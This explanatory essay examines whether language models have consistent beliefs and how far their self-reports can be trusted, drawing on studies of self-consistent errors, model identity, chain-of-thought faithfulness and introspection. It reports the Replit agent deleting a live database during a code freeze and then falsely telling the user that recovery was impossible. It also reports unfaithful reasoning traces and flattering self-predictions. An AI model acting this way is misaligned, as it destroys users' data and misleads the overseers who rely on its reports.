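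*Semantic entropy* uses the variation itself as a warning. The method samples several answers and groups them by meaning, so that "1,611 m" and "It is 1,611 metres high" count as the same answer. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The score is

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group *c*. A split of 0.7 and 0.3 gives a score of 0.61, and complete agreement gives zero. A high score suggests that the model is guessing.

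This works well on guesses but fails on mistakes the model repeats consistently. Tan and colleagues defined a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that the model gives under greedy decoding and repeats in all 15 further samples. They again paired wrong answers with right ones. For errors that varied, semantic entropy gave the wrong answer the higher score in 82% to 92% of pairs. For self-consistent errors, the figure was 36% to 54%, compared with 50% by chance. This is because an error that never varies should score zero, and no right answer can score lower than that.

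Training on a popular misconception could produce a self-consistent error, though Tan and colleagues didn't establish the cause. They found that inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Checking whether a model's answers agree may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that larger models make.

Consistency is still some evidence that an answer is right. In Jacomy and Borra's study, GPT-4 got 54.4% of the birth dates right overall, and 90.8% when it gave the same date for all 32 wordings. But Falcon, a model with 7 billion weights, gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people and was right about only one of them. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which three models had to pick out the genes that met a statistical threshold. Repeated runs gave nearly identical lists, but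 some had no genes in common with the correct one.

Checking an answer with a different model often works better than sampling the same model again. Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 (14 billion weights) made a self-consistent error. To make use of this difference, Tan and colleagues ran the first model's answer through a second model and trained a probe on the second model's internal state. Combining this probe with one trained on the first model improved the detection of self-consistent errors in all the models they tested.

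### From contradiction to disbelief

Some people conclude from these contradictions that language models have no beliefs at all:

1. Anything that has beliefs answers consistently about what it believes.
2. Language models don't answer consistently.
3. So language models have no beliefs.

The second premise is too general. About three-quarters or more of GPT-5's correct answers stayed correct under five rewordings designed to cause errors. A model can answer consistently about the capital of France but inconsistently about the height of a mountain in Queensland. In that case, the argument would at most rule out a belief about the mountain's height.

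The amount of inconsistency also depends on settings that have little to do with belief. In the sampling example, halving the temperature would reduce the rate of disagreement from 42% to 26%, but that probably wouldn't bring the model closer to having beliefs. The contradictions that remain under greedy decoding are better evidence about whether it has them.

Sampled answers might express a degree of belief. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues argued in 2024 that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others, and proposed a way to derive the strength of a model's beliefs from its next-token probabilities. On such a view, a model that gives 1,611 a probability of 0.7 could have one steady opinion even if two samples differ. But a person who is 70% sure of a figure usually gives that figure every time or admits to some doubt. Next-token probabilities also depend on how people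 phrase things, so they are an imperfect measure of confidence in a fact.

Degrees of belief in a claim and in its negation should add up to 1. Suppose a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.8 when asked whether an albatross is an organism, and with a probability of 0.7 when asked whether it is not one. The total is 1.5, so these numbers can't be coherent degrees of belief. One possible defence is that the model overlooked the "not", so its answers no more reveal a contradictory belief than those of a person who misheard the question. That defence works only if such lapses are fairly rare. If a model misread most questions, its answers would give us little reason to attribute any particular belief to it.

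Coherence isn't enough for belief either. A database always gives the same birthplace for Dante, but nobody thinks it believes anything. Herrmann and Levinstein, also in 2024, proposed four standards for deciding whether something inside a model represents a belief: coherence, accuracy, uniformity across different subjects, and use, which requires that the representation affect what the model does.

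### Beliefs in fragments

The first premise also rules out most people. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The three couldn't all be true. Lewis thought his beliefs had been fragmented, with different fragments guiding him in different situations.

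The philosophers Elga and Rayo have developed this idea, arguing that a person can have a piece of information available for one purpose and not for another. For example, someone who can't think of an English word ending in "mt" may confirm immediately that "dreamt" is one. When a model recognises an answer but can't produce it, Gekhman and colleagues compare it to a person with a word on the tip of their tongue.

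People are also inconsistent in ordinary research work. Jacomy and Borra point out that this is why researchers often have several people classify the same data, then measure how much they agree.

With enough fragments, though, this account could fit any set of answers. Saying that a model believes one thing in English and another in Persian explains nothing if we infer each belief only from the answer it is supposed to explain. A fragment has to guide a range of behaviour, so that one answer helps us predict others. The false belief about baking temperatures that Slocum and colleagues trained into Llama did this to some extent, because it affected the code the model wrote for an oven as well as its answers about cakes.

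Lewis also differs from a chatbot in that he revised his three beliefs once he put them together, concluding that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

### Does what a model knows guide what it does?

Broersen (2025) argues in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* that the ability to repair a contradiction separates people from chatbots. People who are shown a contradiction give reasons or excuses, think it over, and change either the behaviour or the belief, whereas a chatbot apologises because it was trained to respond to complaints that way, and may then repeat the mistake.

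Broersen accepts that chatbots have knowledge, in roughly the sense that a book does, but claims that this knowledge never guides their behaviour. A chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly and then play an illegal move. He argues that if its moves depended on the rules it recites, different rules would lead to different moves.

To show that this dependence is missing, he imagines training a model on texts that describe the rules of chess wrongly but report games played by the correct rules. The model would learn both patterns, so it would state the wrong rules but play by the correct ones, and nothing inside it would detect the conflict. He thinks training on ordinary texts hides the problem because human authors mostly play by the rules they describe. He concludes that more training can make knowledge and behaviour match more often but can't connect them.

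The thought experiment shows that next-token prediction allows such a disconnect, but not that every model trained this way must have one. When the rules and the games agree, a network might lower its loss by using the same internal representation for both. Similarly, the small networks studied by Blum and colleagues shared facts between languages under some conditions but not others. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular model uses the same representation for the rules and the games.

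Llama's oven code changed along with what the model had learned about baking, which is the kind of dependence that Broersen denies. He could reply that the training documents taught the statement and the behaviour separately, though this is harder to argue for tasks that involved the fact only indirectly. But direct edits rarely carried over in this way, so the connection is unreliable at best.

Broersen also accepts, in a footnote, that when developers put instructions in a hidden prompt, the chatbot's behaviour depends on stated knowledge, although he thinks this creates new ways for a disconnect to arise. The model's own statements play the same role in a chain of thought. If the model writes down how a knight moves before choosing a move, the rule becomes part of the prompt for that move.

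Reasoning models have also become better at noticing contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on contradictory statements about the relative positions of invented places. GPT-4o noticed the inconsistency 15% of the time, and o4-mini, a model trained to reason, noticed it 99% of the time. This is evidence against the claim that chatbots have no mechanism for detecting conflict. But these contradictions were all in the prompt. A model may not notice that a rule it would state in one conversation conflicts with a move it makes in another, because the two may never appear in the same text.

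The gap between what a model knows and what it answers may be easier to close on multiple-choice questions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that the parts of a model's internal vectors that carried knowledge about the answer were often misaligned with the parts that determined its choice. Adjusting the vectors as the model ran reduced this misalignment and improved its scores without further training. The finding concerns choices between given options, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot's knowledge of chess guides its play.

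Broersen has a separate reason for doubting that chatbots believe anything. He considers believing a mental act of committing to a claim despite uncertainty, and he finds it hard to attribute either the commitment or the uncertainty to a chatbot. If he is right, even a perfectly consistent model might have no beliefs. If belief instead depends on how information guides answers and actions, as Lewis's fragments suggest, we have to ask about each fact separately whether a model believes it. A model that names Paris in every wording, doesn't switch to Lyon when a user insists, and sends a traveller to Paris to visit the French parliament can reasonably be said to believe that Paris is the capital. The same model may have only a pair of probabilities for the height of Mount Bartle Frere.

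## What a model's statements about itself are based on

If a user asks a model which company trained it, or why it gave its last answer, the relevant facts may not have been in its training data. The model usually writes a fluent answer anyway. To judge that answer, we need to know what information the model could have received.

### Six possible sources

A self-report can draw on any of these:

1. *Training texts about AI in general*, such as news stories, science fiction, research papers and chatbot conversations that people have posted online.
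2. *Identity statements taught in post-training*, where developers train the model on examples in which the assistant gives its name and maker.
3. *The system prompt*, which may state the model's name, the date and the tools it can use.
4. *The visible conversation*, including any log of commands the model has run and what they returned.
5. *Inference from its own output.* The model can read an answer it gave earlier and work out a plausible reason for it.
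6. *Internal states.* The activations that produce the self-report may carry information about the computation it describes.

An outside observer could in principle read everything in the first five sources, so only the sixth could give a model privileged access. A self-report can draw on several sources at once, and its wording doesn't reveal which ones.

Here is what could support a true answer to five common questions:

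| Question | Sources that could support a true answer |
|---|---|
| Who made you? | Post-training or the system prompt |
| When does your training data end? | Post-training or the system prompt, or a rough estimate from the latest events the model knows about |
| What can you do? | The system prompt, post-training, or a log of earlier attempts |
| Why did you do that? | The conversation, if the cause is visible there, or internal states, if they still carry it |
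| How sure are you? | Internal states, or earlier answers that show how much the model varies |

The table leaves out general texts about AI because they support a true answer about a model only if that model is typical. A model's stated confidence may have little to do with any of the sources in the last row. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that three of six models did about as well as guessing on the question in the title, while reporting average confidence of 73% to 88%.

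### Who made you?

By 2024, several chatbots had named the wrong company as their own developer. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists Google's Gemini Pro, which identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to name OpenAI as its developer.

A later survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, put questions such as "What is your name?" to 102 models in English and Chinese, without a system prompt. Each model received 56 requests, and 38 models claimed at least once to be a different model. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so most often, at a rate of 77%. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 did so at a rate of 39%, and introduced itself as Anthropic's Claude in reply to "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the mistake only in Chinese, where it claimed to be ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another.

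The survey left out 25 models because every available provider added hidden instructions, which might have contained the answer. A larger survey, *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, checked for such instructions by sending one-token messages. If the provider counted more than about ten tokens, it had added text.

The newest models vary widely in how often they correctly name the company that made them. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, published by a company that resells access to models, covers 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages. The models named their own maker in 84.5% of answers and another company in 8.2%. In most of the rest, they gave no identity or refused to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon were right every time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right only 8.4% of the time and named OpenAI in 77.1% of its answers, although its predecessor, V4 Flash, had been right 96.6%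 of the time. A hidden system prompt that named the maker would raise these scores, so even a perfect score may not reflect anything stored in the weights.

Some models' scores depended heavily on language. Tencent's Hy3 preview scored 98.2% in simplified Chinese and 0.9% in French. This may be because Tencent taught the model its identity mostly in Chinese, and that fact, like many others, carried over poorly to other languages.

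A model may identify itself as another company's product because it was trained on text that the product wrote. When ChatGPT was the only famous assistant, most examples of an AI introducing itself came from ChatGPT. Some developers also use *distillation*, training a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic has publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude on an industrial scale. But distillation isn't the only reason a model might identify itself as Claude, since it could have learned to do so from conversations on the open web.

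In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) made the question harder by hiding it in puzzles, hypothetical situations and fictional scenes, with up to three follow-ups. The share of conversations containing a direct false claim ranged from 0% to 82% across 16 models. It fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain suggest that the later versions had stronger identity training, but they didn't test this.

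Their figures don't measure how often models misname themselves in ordinary conversation, because some of the prompts invited role play. A Gemini model did all the grading, and when the researchers checked some of its verdicts, they found it inconsistent in separating direct claims from hedged ones. Still, a maker's name seems to be like other facts in that a model may fail to give it when the question takes an unfamiliar form.

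Models seem to learn their family name better than their exact version. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models. They named the right family in all but six of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. A reply in the Google developer forum thread *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* explains that a model often guesses its version unless the system prompt states it. When the person who replied asked the same question in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, the answer was "I'm Antigravity."

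A model's habits can identify it more reliably than its statements about itself. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". One model may keep answering "petrichor" where most others answer "lavender", and a set of such oddities distinguishes it. Of 96 services that offered a model under a particular name, 92 matched that name. One of the other four had substituted a different model, one may have used a different reasoning setting, and two remained unexplained. The method needs earlier samples from the model for comparison.

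### When does your training data end?

A model could estimate its knowledge cut-off from the latest events it knows about, but the estimate would probably be too early, because people keep writing about events long after they happen. If 20 web pages about any given month appear during that month, and five more appear each month after, data collected at the end of June would include 20 pages about June and 75 about the previous July. The weights would therefore store little about the last few months before the cut-off.

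Training texts that discuss cut-offs don't help much either, since they mostly describe older models. A model that generalises from them may give a predecessor's cut-off date.

Even a developer's stated cut-off date can differ from what a model has learned. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues collected versions of the same Wikipedia pages from different months and checked which version a model predicted best. For several open models, that version was much older than the stated cut-off. Recent crawls of the web contained many old copies of pages, and the developers' software for removing duplicates missed copies that differed slightly.

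A model's "knowledge cutoff" can mean either the date of its newest training texts or the date up to which its knowledge is reliable. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Opus 4 gave the second, the end of January 2025, although the training data ran to March. A model that repeats a date like this is copying it from the prompt and doesn't need to examine its own knowledge, so the answer is as reliable as the developer who wrote it.

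### Grok's explanations of its suspension

On 11 August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, its built-in chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. When the account came back, users asked Grok what had happened. One answer, according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), was that the suspension followed Grok's statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Another, reported by NDTV, was that Grok "was never suspended" and that a screenshot of the suspension notice was fake. A third, quoted in The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025), was that the reason "remains unclear". Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory answers.

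Grok's weights couldn't have contained the reason for the suspension, because its training had finished before the suspension happened. Its internal states couldn't have contained the reason either, because X suspends an account by changing a setting in its own systems, which doesn't change the network that writes the posts. xAI could have put an explanation in the system prompt, but nothing in these reports suggests that it did. AFP reported that there was no official explanation, while Gizmodo wrote that X had vaguely mentioned "inappropriate posts".

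The remaining source is text on X and elsewhere online. Grok's answer in The Hill also reported, in the third person, what "Grok itself claimed in now-deleted posts" about Gaza. Grok had evidently received its earlier posts, or other people's accounts of them, in its prompt. An explanation that began as a guess could then become evidence for a later explanation.

Different users' questions would also have brought different posts into the prompt, which may be why Grok's explanations conflicted. X may well have suspended the account over the posts about Gaza, but Grok's statement isn't evidence of this unless someone with access to X's records had supplied the reason. Grok's best answer, given the public evidence, was that the reason was "unclear".

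### The Replit agent and the deleted database

The company Replit offers a coding agent, a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and read the results. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, he wrote that the agent had called this impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

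Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options for recovery. Both are possible. The agent's log could show that it had run a command to delete the data and that the database was now empty. But rollback is a function of the platform around the agent, so the log of a deletion wouldn't show whether a rollback would work. The Stack quotes a description of the function as restoring "any database changes". To answer correctly, the agent would have needed that description in its prompt or training data, or to try a rollback. The reports don't establish whether it had the description or could have tried a rollback.

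The agent was wrong to say that recovering the data was "impossible". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. The agent's answer would be a sensible guess from general knowledge, since a completed deletion is permanent in many database systems unless someone has kept a backup. We don't know that the agent reached its answer this way, but statements about what a product can do are particularly prone to this kind of error because developers can add or remove functions without retraining the model.

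The agent also wrote that it had violated Lemkin's instructions and made "a catastrophic error in judgment". The conversation supports the first claim, because it contained both the instructions and the command. The second claim is an explanation of why the agent ran the command, and a log of commands could not confirm it.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

To check an explanation of this kind, researchers need to know how the model actually reached its answer. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how the model added 36 and 59. The graph showed two main paths. One estimated that the total was near 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

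The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it does give 95, but the graph showed no such sequence.

Training texts contain many explanations of how to carry a digit and almost certainly none of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. Training therefore favors learning the first kind of explanation much more than the second. The information about the two paths was in the activations when Claude produced 95, and attention heads could in principle have read some of it later, but apparently they didn't.

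The graph is only an approximation of what happens in Claude, and the question could also be read as a request for a way to do the sum. People also make similar mistakes when they explain themselves. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right and gave reasons such as its quality. When asked whether the position had influenced them, almost all denied it.

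### Does a chain of thought give the real reasons?

Claude explained how it had added the numbers after it had given its answer. A model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so the reasoning in it can affect the answer, but it may still leave out something that had a larger effect.

In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude a prompt with several worked multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. The reasoning they generated supported those answers but hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

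Models trained to reason do better, but they still often don't mention what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues asked models questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

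Lindsey and colleagues traced how a hint can shape a model's reasoning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude couldn't calculate the cosine, but wrote that it was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The attribution graph showed that Claude had worked backwards from the user's answer to get 0.8, although its written steps went from the cosine to the answer.

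A hint like the professor's opinion can change a model's answer without the model having to write anything about it. But METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2025 that when a hint was too complicated to use without reasoning in text, the chain of thought almost always showed that the model had used it.

A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about steps the model had to write down than about influences that can act within a single pass through the network. Some useful computation does not appear in the text, as when meaningless filler improved Gemini's recall. The models in these tests are more than a year old, so the percentages may not hold for newer models.

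### Predicting their own behaviour

People also ask models how they would behave, for example whether they would lie under pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether the answers describe the model that gives them. It used nine evaluations of behaviour and twelve models from six companies, counting three models twice because they were tested with and without reasoning.

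One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on a different one, with a separate rate for each of a range of school and university subjects. The researchers then asked the model to predict its rate in each subject, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the measured rates, and 0 would mean no relationship. They scored a model that gave the same prediction for every subject as 0.

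These are the average correlations across all the evaluations:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model predicts its own behaviour from a short description | 0.04 |
| It also sees its own measured results in other situations | 0.19 |
| It sees the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| It sees the exact questions but predicts for "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
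| Other models see the exact questions and predict for themselves | 0.35 |
| No predictions, only the average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. Giving a model its own record didn't reveal any special knowledge either. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted more accurately from the same records, at 0.28 compared with 0.19.

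Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with the behaviour of every other model. When given the exact questions, models made predictions that correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with the other models' behaviour. If models had useful knowledge of their own tendencies, the first correlation should have been clearly higher.

Poor predictions would mean little if the models all behaved alike, since there would be nothing individual to know. To estimate how much there was, the researchers calculated

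$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement error allows. On a test of factual knowledge, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, because the models found the same subjects hard. On a test of bias in decisions about loans, jobs and parole, it was about 76%. Even there, questions about the model and questions about AI agents in general gave the same correlation, 0.26.

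When models were shown the exact questions, their predictions about themselves added a little accuracy beyond what other models' behaviour could explain, mainly on the tests of bias and of giving in to users. Blandfort and Pawar point out that this could come from reading the questions well, so it doesn't establish self-knowledge. Some of the evaluations also involved long tasks, and the models saw only the beginning of each, so predicting the rest would be hard even with good self-knowledge.

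The one clear effect of asking about the model itself was that the answers became more flattering. Given a short description, models' estimates for harmful behaviours were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models' self-reports were not detectably better, although the study couldn't rule out a small improvement.

Fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour made them better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the improvement didn't transfer broadly to other evaluations. The fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved, so some of their new predictions described their behaviour before fine-tuning.

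Blandfort and Pawar think models mostly learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about AI assistants. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for tracking how it differs from that picture. This would also explain why the answers were so stable. When the researchers split each model's repeated predictions into two halves and compared them, the reliability was between 0.8 and 0.95. Predictions can't correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of their reliability, so random variation in the answers would still have allowed correlations of about 0.9 or more. The predictions from a short description had a correlation of only 0.04.

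Consistent self-reports therefore don't establish that a model knows itself. Contradictory self-reports, like Grok's, are a sign that something is wrong, but agreement may only mean that the model keeps relying on the same general picture. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure, it predicted 0% for every subject, but it did abandon correct answers, more often in some subjects than in others.

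## Experiments on whether models can report their own internal states

Llama 3.3 was wrong to predict that it would never abandon a correct answer, but a correct prediction wouldn't have shown that it knew itself. A model can describe itself accurately as "a transformer-based language model" just because its developers trained it to. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses this example to show that a true self-report may have no connection to the state it describes. To count as introspection, a self-report has to meet three conditions:

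- *Accuracy.* The report has to be true.
- *Grounding.* The state has to cause the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- *Privileged access.* The model has to use information about the state that an outside observer of its text lacks.

### True reports without introspection

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 to report how active one of its neurons was at a particular word. On ordinary text, the reports closely matched the true values. They then changed the neuron's activity while the model was running. For neurons in late layers, the reports didn't reflect the change unless the word was at the very end of the text. The model had apparently learned to work out the neuron's usual activity from the words.

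Tang and colleagues call this *causal bypass*. When they included altered values in training, the reports followed the neuron's real activity much more closely. This also made reports on unaltered text more accurate, particularly for text unlike the training data, such as Bengali.

A report can also depend on a real state without giving the model any advantage over an observer. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Google's Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants, then judged from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low, and was sometimes correct. The paper counts these correct judgments as introspection under a "lightweight" definition, which requires only an accurate report with a causal link to the state.

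In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

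They tested the temperature reports by asking four GPT and Gemini models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Other models judged the same sentences as accurately as the model that wrote them, but none did better than guessing, so there were no accurate self-reports that privileged access could explain.

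Temperature is also unusually hard for a model to report, because the software applies it outside the network and the setting isn't in the activations when the model starts writing. The network could later compare the chosen tokens with the probabilities it had given them, which someone reading the text can't see. These models apparently didn't do that, but their failure is little evidence about whether models can report states that are in the activations.

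### Predicting their own answers

Asking a model to predict its own next answer is a fairer test, because the network can compute that answer. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models what the second character of their response would be if they had to complete a phrase such as "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers checked each prediction by giving the model the phrase in a separate conversation. The model had to make its prediction without a chain of thought, so it couldn't write "Fuji" first and read off the letter.

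Before fine-tuning, the models were about as accurate as someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Any observer could have learned general patterns from those examples, so Binder and colleagues also trained models to predict each other. Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% when GPT-4o predicted Llama's. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted GPT-4o's. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still well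 below Llama's 48.5%.

Llama's predictions also reflected how likely it was to give each answer. On one task, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average gap between the predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. The gap was 21.3 for another model trained on Llama's behaviour. The training examples showed only the most likely answer, so Llama must have got the other probabilities from somewhere else.

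Next, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of predicting itself. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that was only repeating memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

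Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by *self-simulation*, computing the answer it would give and then extracting the property in question, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. This would explain why the models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story, since a network can't compose a whole story internally before it writes its first token.

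It is debatable whether self-simulation counts as self-knowledge. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that self-simulation gives a model information that other models lack. But they argue that introspection in a strong sense requires an internal representation *about* the model's own state, whereas self-simulation only uses that state. Song and colleagues cite the result as evidence of privileged access, but it is a doubtful case under their own definition, because an outsider who can run the model could give it the phrase, read the second letter of the reply, and get a more reliable answer with about as much computation.

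The advantage also disappeared on the more practical question of whether hints or objections such as "Are you sure?" would change a model's answers. After training on this task, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Blandfort and Pawar likewise found little sign that models had special knowledge of their own tendencies. The best evidence that models can predict themselves therefore concerns short answers that they can compute on the spot.

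### Describing preferences learned from examples

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can describe general tendencies they acquired through fine-tuning, which a model can't discover by simulating just one answer. Plunkett and colleagues tested this ability the same year, using preferences that a model couldn't guess from common sense. Singh and colleagues call Plunkett's study the most carefully controlled positive result in this area.

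Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose things such as condos and refrigerators for 100 invented people. The researchers randomly set how much each person cared about five attributes. The training data included the choices but not these weightings. In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they had weighted each attribute. Their reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weightings implied by their choices. Before this training, the models' guesses at those weightings had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01.

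A model can learn such preferences without being able to report them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models. At an early checkpoint, the choices of a model with 32 billion weights correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report anything. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights also learned to make the right choices, but their reports correlated negatively with those choices.

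A model might report its preference accurately by drawing on a separate description of it, which training had stored alongside whatever produces the choices. The report would then be no more introspective than a model's statement of its own name. Atkinson and colleagues investigated this by estimating how much each part of the fine-tuned weights contributed to choices and to reports, in 32 models that reported accurately and 32 that didn't. The average similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others.

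In the inaccurate models, layer 49 mattered most for choices and layer 38 for reports. In the accurate models, layer 38 mattered most for both. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if training stores it early enough in the network for existing language-producing mechanisms to use. Similarly, a model could use a fact in one question format but not in another.

A similarity of 0.34 is still compatible with some separate storage. The reports also described the preferences of invented people, such as Gregor Samsa's taste in washing machines. They may therefore be better evidence of how a model puts learned patterns into words than of whether it has knowledge of itself.

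### Inserting a concept into the activations

Lindsey tested self-report more directly by creating an internal state and asking the model about it. In one trial, he recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on ordinary text. He then told Claude that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it could detect one, adding the difference to its activations while it answered. Claude wrote that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, related to loudness or shouting.

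This method, *concept injection*, tests grounding because it changes the activations but not the prompt. Claude answered before the injection had affected any of its text, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own output.

The wording of the question also matters. If a researcher injects the concept of love, a model might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" just because the injection made that word more likely, even if the model didn't detect anything unusual. Asking whether it detects an injected thought is a better test, because injecting the concept of love doesn't obviously make "yes" a more likely answer than "no".

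Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified about 20% of injected concepts at the best layer and strength. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the models reported almost no injections when there weren't any. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually failed, and that the experiment confirmed only that they detected and named the concept. Claude also described one injected thought as "overly intense", but it may have made that up.

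In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked about the word, Claude wrote that it was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. This was false, because Lindsey had inserted it, but the change in Claude's answer shows that its account of its intentions depended partly on its earlier activations.

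*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ability in an open Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights. The researchers injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about it. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also contained a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The document did more than encourage the model to answer "yes", since without the injection it raised that probability only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

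The same document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. So a model's self-reports can depend on the prompt as much as its answers about a capital city or a mountain do. The Qwen model also did about equally well when the prompt wrongly stated that researchers had changed its weights instead of its activations, so it evidently couldn't distinguish the two kinds of intervention.

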